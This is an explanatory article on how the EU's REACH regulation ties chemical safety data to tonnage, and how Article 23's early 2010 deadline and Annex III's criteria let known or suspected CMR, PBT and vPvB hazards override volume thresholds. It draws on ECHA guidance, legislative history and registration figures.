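# Hazard-based triggers that override volume thresholds in REACH, the EU chemicals regulation

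## How REACH ties safety data to volume, and where hazard counts instead

REACH, Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006, is the European Union's main law on industrial chemicals. Its name stands for registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. A company that makes a chemical substance in the EU or imports one must send safety data to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The amount of data required depends mainly on how many tonnes the company makes or imports each year.

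Two rules in REACH are hazard-based triggers, meaning they impose a duty because of a substance's known or suspected properties where its volume alone would not. Annex III requires fuller data on suspected hazardous substances in the lowest volume range. Article 23 set an early registration deadline for substances known or presumed to cause cancer, genetic damage or harm to reproduction.

### What registration is for and who must do it

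The law before REACH divided chemicals into "existing" substances, which were declared to be on the market in September 1981, and "new" ones, which came later (European Parliament, *Registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals (REACH); European Chemicals Agency*, 2003). Companies had to test the new substances, but information was often missing for the far larger stock of existing ones. In the White Paper that prepared the reform, the European Commission (2001) called this lack of knowledge a cause for concern and pointed to public worry about phthalates in toys and a flame retardant in breast milk.

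REACH makes industry responsible for assessing the safety of its chemicals. Under Recital 19, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2007), registration should require manufacturers and importers to generate data on their substances, use the data to assess the risks, and develop and recommend measures to manage those risks. The dossier they send to ECHA is meant to ensure that they have done so. Article 5, headed "No data, no market", bars companies from making or selling a substance without a registration where REACH requires one.

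The duty starts at one tonne a year per manufacturer or importer. ECHA's *Guidance on registration* (2021) works through what that means in practice:

- A firm that buys registered substances inside the EU and mixes them into paint has no duty to register them. A firm that imports the paint must register each substance in it that reaches one tonne a year, unless an exemption applies.
- Two plants belonging to one legal entity add their volumes together. A parent company and its subsidiary count, and register, separately.
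- Exempt uses drop out of the sum. A company that makes 120 tonnes of magnesium hydroxide, 70 of them for medicines, registers the other 50.

REACH counts volume per company, so the total on the market can be much larger than any one company's volume. If ten unconnected importers each brought in 0.9 tonnes of a substance, they would put nine tonnes on the EU market, and none of the importers would have to register it.

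### The tonnage bands

Above one tonne, REACH sorts each registrant's volume into one of four tonnage bands. Article 12 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (EUR-Lex, 2017) links each band to a list of required information in Annexes VII to X. Registrants in a higher band must submit everything the lower bands require, plus additional information.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Annexes that apply | What the band adds |
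|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | VII, in full or in part | Physicochemical properties; for some substances, also basic toxicity and ecotoxicity data |
| 10 to 100 | VII and VIII | A 28-day repeated-dose study, screening for reproductive toxicity, and a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 | VII to IX | A 90-day study, a study of prenatal development, and long-term tests on aquatic life |
| 1,000 and more | VII to X | A prenatal study in a second species, a fuller reproductive study, and a cancer study in some cases |

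These are standard requirements, but a registrant may omit or replace some tests if it can justify doing so. Before running the tests in Annexes IX and X, it must send ECHA a proposal and wait for a decision.

Only the lowest band is subdivided, which the table shortens to "in full or in part". *Information requirements for the technical dossier for registration*, a summary by the French national research centre (CNRS), gives this split in a footnote to its own table, but it affects many chemicals. *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals* (Botham, Cronin and colleagues, 2023) counted 4,901 registered substances in the 1 to 10 tonne band, or 39% of its total, compared with 2,335, or 19%, in the top band.

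### Why volume, and what it leaves out

The legislators gave two reasons for using volume. The first is that volume indicates how far people and the environment might be exposed to a substance (Recital 34). The second is financial, as Recital 25 makes companies responsible for assessment above a certain volume "to enable them to carry the associated burden". Volume is also practical because a company can find its tonnage in its own records before any testing.

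Botham and colleagues, a group of toxicologists from chemical companies, universities and a British health agency, accept both reasons but call tonnage a "pragmatic but clearly imperfect surrogate" for human exposure, because exposure also depends on a substance's physical properties and on how people use it. Five tonnes of an ingredient in a household glue could reach thousands of people, while 5,000 tonnes of a process chemical might stay inside pipework. They think such mismatches are inevitable across the more than 20,000 registered substances, but they did not count them, which would have required examining each substance's uses.

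Volume is a rough guide to exposure, but it does not indicate how toxic a substance is, because toxicity depends on chemical structure. Rudén and Hansson (2009), in *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step*, point out that a highly toxic substance made in quantities below one tonne may cause more trouble than a less toxic one made in far larger volumes.

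This rests on the difference between hazard and risk. Hazard is a substance's capacity to do harm, while risk is the chance that it will do harm in practice, which depends on exposure as well as hazard. Suppose a factory makes a carcinogen, keeps it rigorously contained, and turns all of it into another chemical on the same site. The hazard is the same as it would be if the carcinogen were in a varnish on a shop shelf, but the risk is much smaller because hardly anyone is exposed to it.

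Under Article 17 of REACH, a manufacturer of an on-site isolated intermediate used under strictly controlled conditions submits only the information it can supply without additional testing. This allowance can also put a substance in a lower tonnage band. In one of ECHA's examples, a company makes 2,300 tonnes of a substance and uses 1,700 of them as a contained intermediate. The remaining 600 tonnes set the data requirements, so the company must submit the data for the 100 to 1,000 tonne band rather than the top band.

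Specialists disagree about whether to assess hazard or exposure first. *A framework for chemical safety assessment incorporating new approach methodologies within REACH* describes one camp that wants to identify the hazard first, because it should determine how anyone may use the chemical. The other camp starts from exposure and investigates only the hazards that matter for it. Starting from hazard can lead to unnecessary studies that use up time, money and animals. Starting from exposure avoids those studies but leaves gaps in the data when somebody finds a new use for the chemical.

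The tonnage bands mix the two approaches. They prescribe hazard tests but use volume, a crude measure of exposure, to decide which ones. The intermediates rule corrects for this by requiring less data where exposure is low. Annex III and Article 23 add to a company's duties or bring them forward where the hazard is high.

### Phase-in, CMR, PBT and vPvB

Both triggers apply only to *phase-in substances*, which are broadly those already on the EU market before REACH. Most qualify because they appear in the European Inventory of Existing Commercial Chemical Substances (EINECS), which in principle lists every substance on the market on 18 September 1981. Article 3(20) adds two smaller groups, including substances that a company had made in the EU in the 15 years before REACH but had not sold. They are called phase-in substances because the law brought them in by stages after REACH entered into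 force on 1 June 2007. According to recital 42, registering them all at once would have overloaded companies and authorities. All other substances are *non-phase-in* substances and never benefited from the later deadlines.

A *CMR substance* is carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic to reproduction. EU law grades these substances by the strength of the evidence. Under the older Directive 67/548/EEC, category 1 meant a known effect in humans and required human data, category 2 meant a presumed effect, for which animal data were enough, and category 3 meant a suspected effect. The newer Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008 renames the first two categories 1A and 1B, and uses category 2 for the suspected effects formerly in category 3. Article 23 uses the old labels, while the current version of Annex III uses the new ones. In both, the CMR criterion covers known and presumed effects (1A and 1B, formerly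 1 and 2) but not suspected ones.

*PBT* stands for persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic. A persistent substance breaks down slowly, and a bioaccumulative one builds up in living things. *vPvB* means very persistent and very bioaccumulative, and the criteria for this group do not require toxicity. According to Recital 76, both groups are of very high concern. Yearly volume is an especially poor basis for regulating them because small amounts released year after year can add up.

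Any of these substances is hard to identify at low volume because REACH mostly requires the necessary tests only in the upper tonnage bands. Rudén and Hansson compared REACH's data requirements with the EU's classification criteria. They found that the data would not be enough to classify a carcinogen below 1,000 tonnes, or to identify a PBT or vPvB substance below 100 tonnes. Even above those levels, registrants could seek to omit some of the tests. A hazard-based trigger that starts at one tonne therefore needs other evidence. Article 23 relied on existing classifications, while Annex III relies on prediction, including computer models known as (Q)SARs that estimate a substance's properties from its chemical structure.

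### What each trigger changes

Annex III changes what a dossier must contain within the 1 to 10 tonne band. By default, the registrant of a phase-in substance in that band supplies only physicochemical information and any other relevant data they already have. The registrant must supply full Annex VII data, which adds basic toxicological and ecotoxicological information, if predictions indicate that the substance is likely to be CMR, PBT or vPvB, or if it has widespread use and a predicted hazard of any kind.

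According to ECHA's strategy paper on Annex III, the European Parliament introduced the annex at first reading in 2005 to reduce testing on low-volume phase-in substances with no predicted risk. A suspected hazard removes that relief, so it is fair to call it an override. Other substances never had this relief, since the opening of reachonline.eu's *Annex VII* applies the full list to every non-phase-in substance from one tonne and to every substance from 10 tonnes, whether or not anyone suspects a hazard.

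A substance that meets the Annex III criteria stays in its tonnage band, but its registrant must submit all the information listed in Annex VII, the lowest tier, instead of only part of it. The registrant of a suspected carcinogen at five tonnes a year, for example, does not have to submit Annex VIII studies or a chemical safety report.

The ordinary registration deadlines for phase-in substances depended on volume: 1 December 2010 from 1,000 tonnes, 1 June 2013 from 100 tonnes, and 1 June 2018 from one tonne. Under Article 23, substances with a CMR classification in old category 1 or 2 had to meet the 2010 deadline from one tonne upwards. Article 23 affected only the deadline, and Article 12 still determined what went into the dossier.

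Three phase-in substances, each made by one company at five tonnes a year, show how the two rules work together. The first shows no sign of hazard. Its maker had until 2018 to register and could submit reduced data. Models predict that the second is a carcinogen, but it has no official classification. Its maker also had until 2018 but had to submit full Annex VII data. The third was already classified as a category 2 carcinogen under the old directive. Its maker had to register by 2010, seven and a half years before the other two. It also had to submit full Annex VII data, because the classification counts as evidence under Annex III. At 50 tonnes a year, all three makers would have had to submit the same standard data, under Annexes VII and VIII, and only the third would have had the earlier deadline.

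The last registration deadline under Article 23 passed in 2018, so companies must now register any non-exempt substance before they make or import it at one tonne or more. Annex III still affects what goes into new dossiers in the lowest tonnage band.

Neither trigger applies below one tonne a year, so a company making 900 kilograms a year of a proven carcinogen has no duty to register it. According to Recital 28, scientific research normally takes place below that level. That is a reason to exempt small quantities, but Article 6 does not limit the exclusion to research. Rudén and Hansson regard the exclusion as one of the compromises made to get the law working, and describe these small quantities as outside REACH altogether. This slightly overstates the exclusion, because the power to restrict or ban substances covers everything within the law's scope, with minor exemptions. An authority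 can therefore still act against a chemical made in small amounts, although it would have to do so without a registration dossier.

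## The 2010 deadline for known carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants

Article 23 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) gave companies time to register phase-in substances. It lists provisions that "shall not apply" to these substances until a set date, including Article 5, the "no data, no market" rule, and Article 6, the general duty to register. Both articles took effect for a substance on its set date, so the last day for filing was the day before: 30 November 2010, 31 May 2013 or 31 May 2018.

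Three groups of phase-in substances had to meet the 2010 deadline:

- substances with a CMR classification in category 1 or 2, from one tonne a year;
- substances classified as very toxic to aquatic organisms, with possible long-term effects in water, from 100 tonnes a year (the old directive's code for this was R50/53);
- all substances from 1,000 tonnes a year, whatever their hazards.

The rest kept the ordinary dates for their volume.

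| Tonnes a year, per company | CMR category 1 or 2 | R50/53 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 2010 | 2018 | 2018 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2010 | 2010 | 2013 |
| 1,000 and more | 2010 | 2010 | 2010 |

The CMR rule made the most difference at low volumes. It brought registration forward by seven and a half years for substances below 100 tonnes and by two and a half years for those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, but didn't change the deadline for higher volumes. The R50/53 rule changed the deadline only for substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes.

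REACH counts volume per company, so two companies could have different deadlines for the same unclassified chemical. For a CMR substance, though, every company at one tonne or more had the same deadline. A company only had to reach the relevant tonnage once after 1 June 2007 for the deadline to apply, so cutting production later did not postpone it.

The same deadlines applied to substances that finished goods release on purpose, such as the fragrance in a scented toy. This was a late change. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), a note dated 8 December, records a proposal to align the deadlines for these substances with those for other substances.

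### Pre-registration

Companies could rely on the later, transitional dates only if they pre-registered. According to the Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, the main window ran from 1 June to 1 December 2008. To pre-register under the draft of 30 November 2005, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), a company had to give the substance's name and identity codes, its own contact details, and the deadline and tonnage band it expected.

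Companies that pre-registered the same substance joined a forum to share existing studies and avoid repeating them. Members who classified the substance differently also had to agree on a classification. For a borderline CMR substance, the agreed classification could determine the registration deadline as well as the label.

An earlier draft would have applied the hazard rule to pre-registration too. *REACH*, the UK Presidency's first compromise text in the Council in 2005, would have given companies with substances in the 2010 group six months from the law's entry into force to pre-register, and other companies four and a half years. By late October the UK Presidency (2005) had replaced this with a single period for all companies, to simplify the procedure and give the new agency time to start work.

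Companies that began making or importing a phase-in substance after the window closed could pre-register late. The November draft required them to file within six months of their first manufacture or import, and at least 12 months before the substance's deadline. For a CMR substance, this option therefore ended around the end of November 2009.

Two hypothetical companies have each imported two tonnes a year of a different phase-in substance since 2006, and both pre-register in autumn 2008. One substance is already classified as a category 2 carcinogen, so its importer must register by 30 November 2010. The other substance has no classification, so its importer has until 31 May 2018. The second company would face the 2010 deadline on volume alone only if it imported at least 1,000 tonnes a year.

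A company that starts importing the carcinogen in 2012, again at two tonnes a year, must register first because the suspension has ended. If it imports the same amount of the unclassified substance instead, it can pre-register late and wait until 2018 to register.

### Whose classification counted

The CMR rule applied to substances "classified" under Directive 67/548/EEC. Suspicion based on a computer model, a structurally similar known carcinogen, or a category 3 classification was not enough.

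It was less clear whose classification counted. Annex I of the directive was an official list of substances that the European Commission had classified after discussion in expert groups. Annex VI set out the criteria that manufacturers and importers had to apply to substances not on the list. If Article 23 covered only the official list, a company that had classified its own unlisted substance as a carcinogen could still have waited until 2018 to register it.

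ECHA's *Frequently Asked Questions about REACH* (2010) rejected that reading, so a company's own classification counted as well. It gave two reasons. First, the directive provided for both kinds of classification, so a substance that met the criteria was classified "in accordance with" it whether or not it appeared on the list. Second, the early deadline was meant to collect information sooner on the most worrying substances, and an unlisted carcinogen is as worrying as a listed one. ECHA had agreed the answer with the Commission and the national helpdesks, but it was guidance, not law. ECHA added the question only in November 2009, about a year after the main pre-registration window had closed and a year before the deadline.

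The broad reading fits the aim of the rule better, though it is harder to enforce. An inspector can look up a substance on a list, but to show that a company should have classified a substance itself, the inspector has to know what evidence the company had.

According to the same ECHA answer, from 1 December 2010 a manufacturer or importer that obtained evidence that its substance met the CMR criteria had to register it "immediately". The same applied to R50/53 substances at 100 tonnes or more. In the example above, if the importer had received a study in 2012 showing that its unclassified substance was a category 2 carcinogen, it would have had to register immediately instead of by 2018. The answer mentions no grace period, although a dossier takes time to prepare.

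The 2010 deadline depended on someone having evidence of the hazard. Rudén and Hansson found that the data required below 1,000 tonnes would not provide that evidence for a carcinogen. An untested carcinogen at two tonnes a year therefore kept the 2018 deadline, and its manufacturer had a reason not to investigate its hazards closely before then.

### Why R50/53 stood in for PBT and vPvB

The R50/53 rule came from an attempt to prioritise PBT and vPvB substances. The European Parliament's *Registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals (REACH)* summarises an earlier Council debate in which national delegations wanted to explore adding "potential PBTs and vPvBs" to the substances registered first. They also wanted a workable, cost-effective solution that gave industry some certainty. The Council noted that a risk-based approach would be difficult to apply at registration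 and might suit later stages of REACH better.

The UK Presidency's compromise text, first issued on 6 September 2005, turned this into a rule. The Presidency proposed including potential PBT and vPvB substances in the first phase from 100 tonnes, and described them as "in practice those classified as R50-53". The draft article itself mentioned only the R50/53 classification, not PBT or vPvB.

The likely reason is that companies could check for R50/53 but mostly could not check for the other two. Many already had an R50/53 classification on their safety data sheets, whereas the old directive had no PBT or vPvB class to look up. Testing for these properties was slow and expensive, so a deadline three years after the law took effect could hardly depend on it. The European Commission's *Review of certain provisions of Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2020) puts the cost of a single study of how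 a substance builds up in aquatic species at about €62,000, and the cost of the whole range of relevant tests at about €261,000, although no substance would need all of them.

The label only partly overlaps with PBT and vPvB. It requires high toxicity to aquatic life, so a vPvB substance that did not poison fish, water fleas or algae at low concentrations would not carry it. The label could also cover substances that are not PBT, because a substance could qualify for the R53 part by breaking down slowly or by tending to accumulate, while a PBT substance must do both. Any PBT substance between one and 100 tonnes a year kept its 2018 deadline even if it had the label.

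Governments do not seem to have disputed the R50/53 rule, which was still in the draft of 30 November 2005. The Council's note of 8 December lists the disputes that ministers had yet to settle, even narrow ones such as whether to exempt cement clinker and ceramic frits from registration, but does not mention the rule. Ministers agreed on the operative text on 13 December, according to the Council of the European Union (2006). When the Council adopted its formal position the following June, the summary in the European Parliament's *Registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals (REACH)* (2006) still described the group as potentially PBT substances, identified by "current classification criteria".

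### What the first deadline brought in

The first deadline brought in 27,418 complete dossiers for 5,346 substances, according to the European Commission's *Annex 4 Implementation state of play* (2018). This count includes dossiers that arrived up to the end of 2011, 13 months after the deadline. ECHA's *General Report for 2010* gives an earlier and rounder figure of 25,000 dossiers on 4,300 substances. By comparison, ECHA gave registration numbers to 9,030 submissions after the 2013 deadline.

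Both totals for 2010 combine the three groups, so neither shows how many substances were included because of their hazards. By the same date, companies had to register most of the chemicals made in the largest volumes.

The European Commission's 2013 review of REACH, summarised in the same annex, found that many dossiers did not comply with the law, some of them because of problems with the identity of the substance. When a dossier was filed, ECHA checked only that it was complete, not the quality of the data. The review also found that registrants had not adequately assessed PBT and vPvB properties, which is a weak result for the R50/53 rule because its purpose was to get potential PBT and vPvB substances registered early.

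### How many low-volume CMR substances met the date

The figures are better for CMR substances at low volume. For its 2020 review, the Commission used ECHA's records of every substance registered at 1 to 10 tonnes by the end of 2019. Those records include 280 phase-in CMR substances, some of which other companies had also registered at higher volumes.

| Phase-in CMR substances registered at 1 to 10 tonnes | Total, end of 2019 | Registered in 2010 | Share |
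|---|---|---|---|
| Also registered above 10 tonnes | 206 | 113 | 55% |
| Registered only at 1 to 10 tonnes | 74 | 25 | 34% |
| All | 280 | 138 | 49% |

The 113 substances in the first row are weak evidence that the CMR rule worked, because some of them probably had a registrant above 1,000 tonnes that would have had to file in 2010 anyway. The 25 in the second row are stronger evidence, since on volume alone their registrants could have waited until 2018. But a company may have registered a larger volume of one of these substances in 2010 and cut back afterwards.

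The rule's effect is easier to see in the dossiers, because each one belongs to a company and a tonnage band. The European Commission counted 1,653 CMR dossiers from 929 companies in the 1 to 10 tonne band, and 983 of the dossiers (59%) dated from 2010. The CMR rule is the obvious reason most of these companies filed that early. The 1,653 include dossiers for 14 substances that companies had notified under the older law and that never had a phase-in deadline, so the share for phase-in substances alone may differ slightly. A few widely traded chemicals account for a large share of the dossiers. For example, 188 companies took part in registering ethylene oxide.

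That leaves 142 phase-in CMR substances and 670 dossiers that do not date from 2010. These figures do not measure non-compliance. The Commission's table counts registrations made "in 2010", but Article 23 allowed companies to register before the deadline, so a few may have filed in 2008 or 2009. There are three other explanations.

Many of the substances were probably classified as CMR only after 2010. The Commission took the hazard classes from the dossiers at the end of 2019, so a substance counts as CMR even if nobody knew of the hazard in 2010. Of the CMR substances that companies had also registered above 10 tonnes, 63% had an official EU classification. The others had only the companies' own classifications, which may change whenever a new study comes in. Official classifications could be recent too, because the EU kept adding to its list after 2010.

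Later market entry better explains many of the dossiers. A company that began importing a well-known carcinogen in 2015 had to file its own dossier that year, even if others had registered the substance long before. Importers, and the EU representatives that foreign manufacturers appoint to register for them, filed almost nine in ten of the dossiers in this band. This fits later entry, because starting to import a chemical or changing supplier is easier than opening a plant. A company whose volume first passed one tonne after 2010 would look the same in the records as a new entrant.

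Some companies may have filed late, in breach of the law. Large companies submitted 61% of their dossiers in 2010, compared with 52% for small and medium-sized companies. Smaller companies may have been more likely to overlook the deadline or misjudge whether their own classification counted, but they may also have entered the market later. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

Separating these explanations would require knowing when each company first handled a tonne of the substance and when the substance first met the CMR criteria. The Commission mentions neither date in its description of ECHA's data, which lists registration dates, tonnage bands, types of registrant and hazard classes. The count also omits companies that should have registered a CMR substance but never did, which is the kind of breach that would matter most.

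## The two Annex III tests for substances at 1 to 10 tonnes

Because Annex III needs only a prediction of hazard, it can apply, unlike Article 23, to substances that nobody has tested.

Article 12(1), reproduced on the website REACH Online as *Article 12*, requires every dossier to include all the relevant physicochemical, toxicological and ecotoxicological information the registrant already has. Points (a) and (b) set minimums for the lowest tonnage band. Under point (a), non-phase-in substances need all the information in Annex VII, as do phase-in substances that meet at least one of the two criteria in Annex III. Under point (b), phase-in substances that meet neither criterion need only the physicochemical information in section 7 of Annex VII.

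The two criteria are built from three conditions:

- A: the substance is likely, on the basis of models or other evidence, to meet the criteria for CMR category 1A or 1B, or the criteria for PBT or vPvB.
- D: the substance has dispersive or diffuse uses, particularly in consumer mixtures or consumer articles.
- H: the substance is likely, on the same kinds of evidence, to meet the classification criteria for any health or environmental hazard class.

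Full data are due if A or (D and H) holds. A substance that meets only D, or only H, keeps the reduced requirements.

The two criteria overlap, because a CMR substance in category 1A or 1B meets the first criterion and also belongs to a health hazard class, which satisfies the hazard condition of the second. If it has dispersive uses, the second criterion already requires full data. For CMR substances, the first criterion therefore changes the outcome only when the use is contained. The hazard condition of the second criterion also covers suspected CMR substances in category 2, which the first leaves out. Purely physical hazards such as flammability count towards neither criterion, but every registrant has to submit data on them.

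### Why only the lesser hazards need widespread use

Neither Article 12 nor Annex III gives a reason for treating the two groups differently. It is probably because the hazards under A are serious even when few people are exposed. Cancer and harm to an unborn child are often irreversible, and small releases of a persistent substance add up. A skin irritant mostly harms people who touch it, so the number of people exposed matters more.

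Suppose three companies each make five tonnes a year of a phase-in substance. The first makes a suspected carcinogen that two factories use as a processing aid in closed equipment, and it must submit full data. The second sells a suspected skin irritant to the same factories for the same purpose, and it can submit reduced data. The third puts that irritant in a household cleaner, so it must submit full data.

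The second Annex III criterion applies only to substances that have dispersive or diffuse uses and are predicted to meet the classification criteria for any health or environmental hazard class, including those for mild hazards. Without the condition on use, any suspected health or environmental hazard would disqualify a substance from the reduced information requirements.

Registrants of substances that meet A also can't use low exposure to avoid the required tests later. The opening of Annex VII on reachonline.eu allows them to adapt the tests under the general rules in Annex XI, except the section on exposure. The maker of the suspected carcinogen therefore can't avoid the tests by showing that the equipment is sealed. If the substance were an intermediate under strictly controlled conditions, separate, shorter requirements would apply.

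D is broader than the word "consumer" suggests. ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017), a guide with eleven worked scenarios, treats all of these as dispersive or diffuse:

- any use by consumers;
- use by professional workers outside industrial sites, such as decorators or cleaners;
- use in articles, unless the articles stay on industrial sites;
- use at industrial sites, unless it is limited to a few sites and takes place under rigorous containment.

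According to ECHA's 2021 guidance, a company that wants to show D doesn't apply has to leave all such uses out of its dossier, advise its customers against them and describe the containment. For registrants who want authorities to treat a substance as a low priority, the guidance gives "fewer than five" as an example of "a few sites". D has no minimum quantity, so a few kilograms in a product for professional users can be enough.

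### How little evidence is enough

Annex III sets no probability threshold for "likely" and no minimum quality for the (Q)SAR predictions "or other evidence" it accepts. Grounds for expecting that the substance would meet the criteria are enough, even if the registrant hasn't shown that it is hazardous.

ECHA's 2021 guidance sets an even lower bar for meeting the Annex III criteria, because an indication is weaker than the likelihood required by the legal text. Under the guidance, a substance falls outside Annex III only if there is "no indication" that it has a CMR, PBT or vPvB property and, if it has dispersive uses, no indication that it would need a hazard classification. For example, a model's prediction might be weak grounds for suspecting a substance that most toxicologists would still expect to be harmless. The registrant could argue for reduced data under the legal text, but would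 first have to deal with the indication under ECHA's wording.

The scenarios in ECHA's 2017 guide show what kinds of evidence count. In one, a publication reports harm to aquatic organisms at concentrations that would require classification, but the study is "not well reported". ECHA still treats it as an indication, and because the substance will end up in a consumer product, the company needs full data. In another scenario, the evidence is customer complaints.

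Another difficulty with A is that category 1B differs from category 2 mainly in how convincing the animal studies are, and a model that estimates whether a chemical causes cancer can't really predict how convincing future studies would be. In practice, ECHA doesn't seem to have tried to separate the two categories. Its scenarios describe a substance with indications of being "a possible carcinogen" as likely to meet A.

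A registrant can rebut the suspicion with better evidence. For example, if a model flags a substance as a carcinogen but the registrant has data showing that it isn't one, test A no longer applies. A registrant can therefore lose the relief because of weak evidence, but usually needs stronger evidence to regain it.

### What full data add

The reduced data cover thirteen physicochemical properties, including melting point, water solubility, flammability and particle size. They also include the partition coefficient, which measures how a substance divides between octanol (an oily alcohol) and water and gives an early indication of whether it will build up in living things. Registrants may omit properties that make no sense for their substance, such as the boiling point of a solid that melts above 300°C.

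In one of ECHA's scenarios, a company that qualifies for reduced data has already tested its pigment for skin irritation and found none. The company has to include that result but doesn't have to run any new health or environmental tests.

Full Annex VII data also include the tests below. The health tests come from REACH Online's copy of section 8 of the annex, in a version from around the 2018 deadline, and the environmental tests come from ECHA's guide.

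| Added test | What it examines | Use in checking a suspected CMR, PBT or vPvB property |
|---|---|---|
| Skin corrosion and irritation | Damage to skin, in laboratory tests without live animals | None |
| Eye damage and irritation | Damage to eyes, also without live animals at first | None |
| Skin sensitisation | Allergic reactions, using mice only if other methods are unsuitable or inconclusive | None |
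| Gene mutation in bacteria | Whether the substance causes mutations | Some, for mutagens and for carcinogens that act by causing mutations |
| Acute oral toxicity | Poisoning from a swallowed dose | None |
| Short-term toxicity to water fleas | Harm to small aquatic animals | Some, for the "toxic" part of PBT |
| Growth of algae | Harm to aquatic plants | Some, for the "toxic" part of PBT |
| Ready biodegradability | Whether microbes break the substance down quickly | A quick breakdown is good evidence against persistence |

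None of these tests is a cancer or reproductive study, so a company that has to submit full data because its substance may harm fertility won't test the substance's effect on fertility. The bacterial test comes closest to the hazards under A. But a positive result in bacteria doesn't show that a substance damages human or animal cells, and a negative one doesn't rule out carcinogens that work in other ways.

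After a positive result, registrants in the lowest band had to consider further mutagenicity studies. REACH Online's *Toxicological information* lists the standard follow-up in mammalian cells under Annex VIII, which starts at 10 tonnes. From 100 tonnes, Annex IX requires registrants to propose a study in live animals if they have a positive result from cells and no such study already.

The tests are more useful for PBT and vPvB properties, mainly because they can rule those properties out. A substance that microbes break down within weeks is unlikely to be persistent. Failing this biodegradation test doesn't establish that a substance is persistent, and the studies that would settle the question are required only at higher tonnages.

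So the tests suit the second criterion much better than the first. If a company suspects that its glue ingredient irritates skin, Annex VII includes a test that can show whether it does. If it suspects that the ingredient causes cancer, the full data set will mostly cover other hazards. Those data still have some value for labelling and safe handling, but they may not resolve the suspicion about cancer.

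Full data can also require fewer tests than the name suggests. In another of ECHA's examples, a company knows from experience that its substance is corrosive to skin, so it can omit the tests for eye irritation, sensitisation and acute oral toxicity. Because it already has a biodegradability result, it has only three gaps to fill, with tests on water fleas, algae and bacteria.

A company that qualifies for reduced data can choose to submit the full set anyway, and ECHA will then waive the registration fee.

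### ECHA's worked scenarios

Five scenarios from ECHA's guide show how the conditions combine. The "inventory" in the table is ECHA's published list of substances likely to meet the Annex III criteria.

| Scenario | What the company knows | A | D | H | Data due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The substance is in a hobby glue. It isn't in the inventory, and searches find no sign of a hazard. | No | Yes | No | Reduced |
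| 2 | The inventory flags a possible carcinogen, but the company's data show that it isn't one. There are no dispersive uses and no signs of other hazards. | No | No | No | Reduced |
| 5 | The substance is in a consumer article. It isn't in the inventory, but experience or a comparison with another substance suggests a health or environmental hazard. | No | Yes | Yes | Full |
| 8 | The inventory flags a possible carcinogen, but the company's data show that it isn't one. Consumers use the substance, and the company expects an environmental classification. | No | Yes | Yes | Full |
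| 10 | Customers report that workers who handle the substance without gloves get red skin. A distributor sells small quantities for professional use. | No | Yes | Yes | Full |

Scenarios 1 and 5 both involve consumer products, but only the company in Scenario 5 has any reason to suspect a hazard. Thousands of people may use the hobby glue, but its maker can register it without new toxicity tests as long as the search for evidence finds nothing that points to a hazard.

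The companies in scenarios 2 and 8 have the same warning about cancer, and both can rebut it. The company in scenario 8 still needs full data, because ruling out one severe hazard doesn't rule out the lesser ones. It must also submit the information showing the environmental hazard and label the substance accordingly.

Scenario 10 has the weakest evidence of the five. ECHA counts complaints of red skin from workers without gloves as an indication of skin effects and tells the company to investigate them, even though the complaints aren't test results and the redness could have other causes. The company may be able to omit some of the other data because its substance doesn't dissolve in water.

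The table has no case where A applies, but the guide gives two. In scenario 7, the inventory flags the substance as a possible carcinogen and the company's own data confirm this, so the company needs full data whatever the use. In scenario 9, the substance isn't in the inventory, but one with a very similar structure is listed for suspected CMR properties. The company expects similar effects, so it decides to submit full data.

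In scenario 9, ECHA also warns that if the company had already been making the substance and knew of its "potential" CMR properties, it should have registered by the 2010 deadline. This goes even further than ECHA's earlier answer on the deadline, which required evidence that met the classification criteria. Resemblance to a suspected carcinogen would rarely meet those criteria.

None of the eleven scenarios includes a substance that meets H but not D, such as the irritant in closed equipment in the earlier example. An example would have been helpful because this is the only combination in which contained use exempts a company from the tests.

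### How Parliament created the exemption

Annex III came out of a dispute over how much testing to require for small-volume chemicals. In 2005, committees of the European Parliament pressed for lighter requirements. Agence Europe's *Industry and internal market committee call for simplified registration procedure* reports a call for simplified registration at 1 to 10 tonnes and at 10 to 100 tonnes. About two-thirds of the 30,000 substances that REACH was expected to cover were in the 1 to 10 tonne band.

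At its first reading on 17 November 2005, Parliament adopted a compromise on registration that eased the requirements for substances at 1 to 10 tonnes. The socialist, centre-right and liberal groups had agreed the compromise, which passed by 438 votes to 144, with 15 abstentions. In its summary, Parliament calls the resulting provisions "diluted" and describes the new rule as a "targeted approach" for this tonnage band, where impact studies had found that the costs of REACH would be higher.

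The concern was partly that companies would stop selling these chemicals. According to an answer in the Irish parliament the following month, the lower requirements were meant "to minimise the risk of withdrawal of these vulnerable substances" (Oireachtas, 2005). A set of tests costs about the same for two tonnes of a chemical as for two thousand, so a company with small sales has less revenue to pay for it.

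The rule is therefore an exemption that a suspected hazard removes.

The criteria changed before the law was final. The version in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2005), where they appear as Annex Ic, differs from the final one in several ways:

- For the severe hazards, an "indication" that the substance "may meet" the criteria was enough. The final text requires that it be "likely" to meet them.
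- The draft covered CMR classification in general. The final text covers only known and presumed CMR substances.
- The draft named consumer and professional use. It counted consumer articles only if they were meant to release the substance, a condition that the final text doesn't contain.
- A company whose substance met the severe-hazard criterion also had to carry out a chemical safety assessment, which Article 12 no longer requires at this tonnage.

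The last change matters most for suspected carcinogens. Parliament's version would have required their makers to assess the substance's risks as well as submit the basic tests. In the final law, meeting A has the same consequence as meeting both D and H, so the more serious suspicion brings no extra duty. ECHA's later "no indication" wording is closer to Parliament's draft than to the final law.

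Parliament also wanted the agency to provide an online (Q)SAR tool that small companies could use easily. The final annex mentions (Q)SARs but does not commit the agency to providing such a tool.

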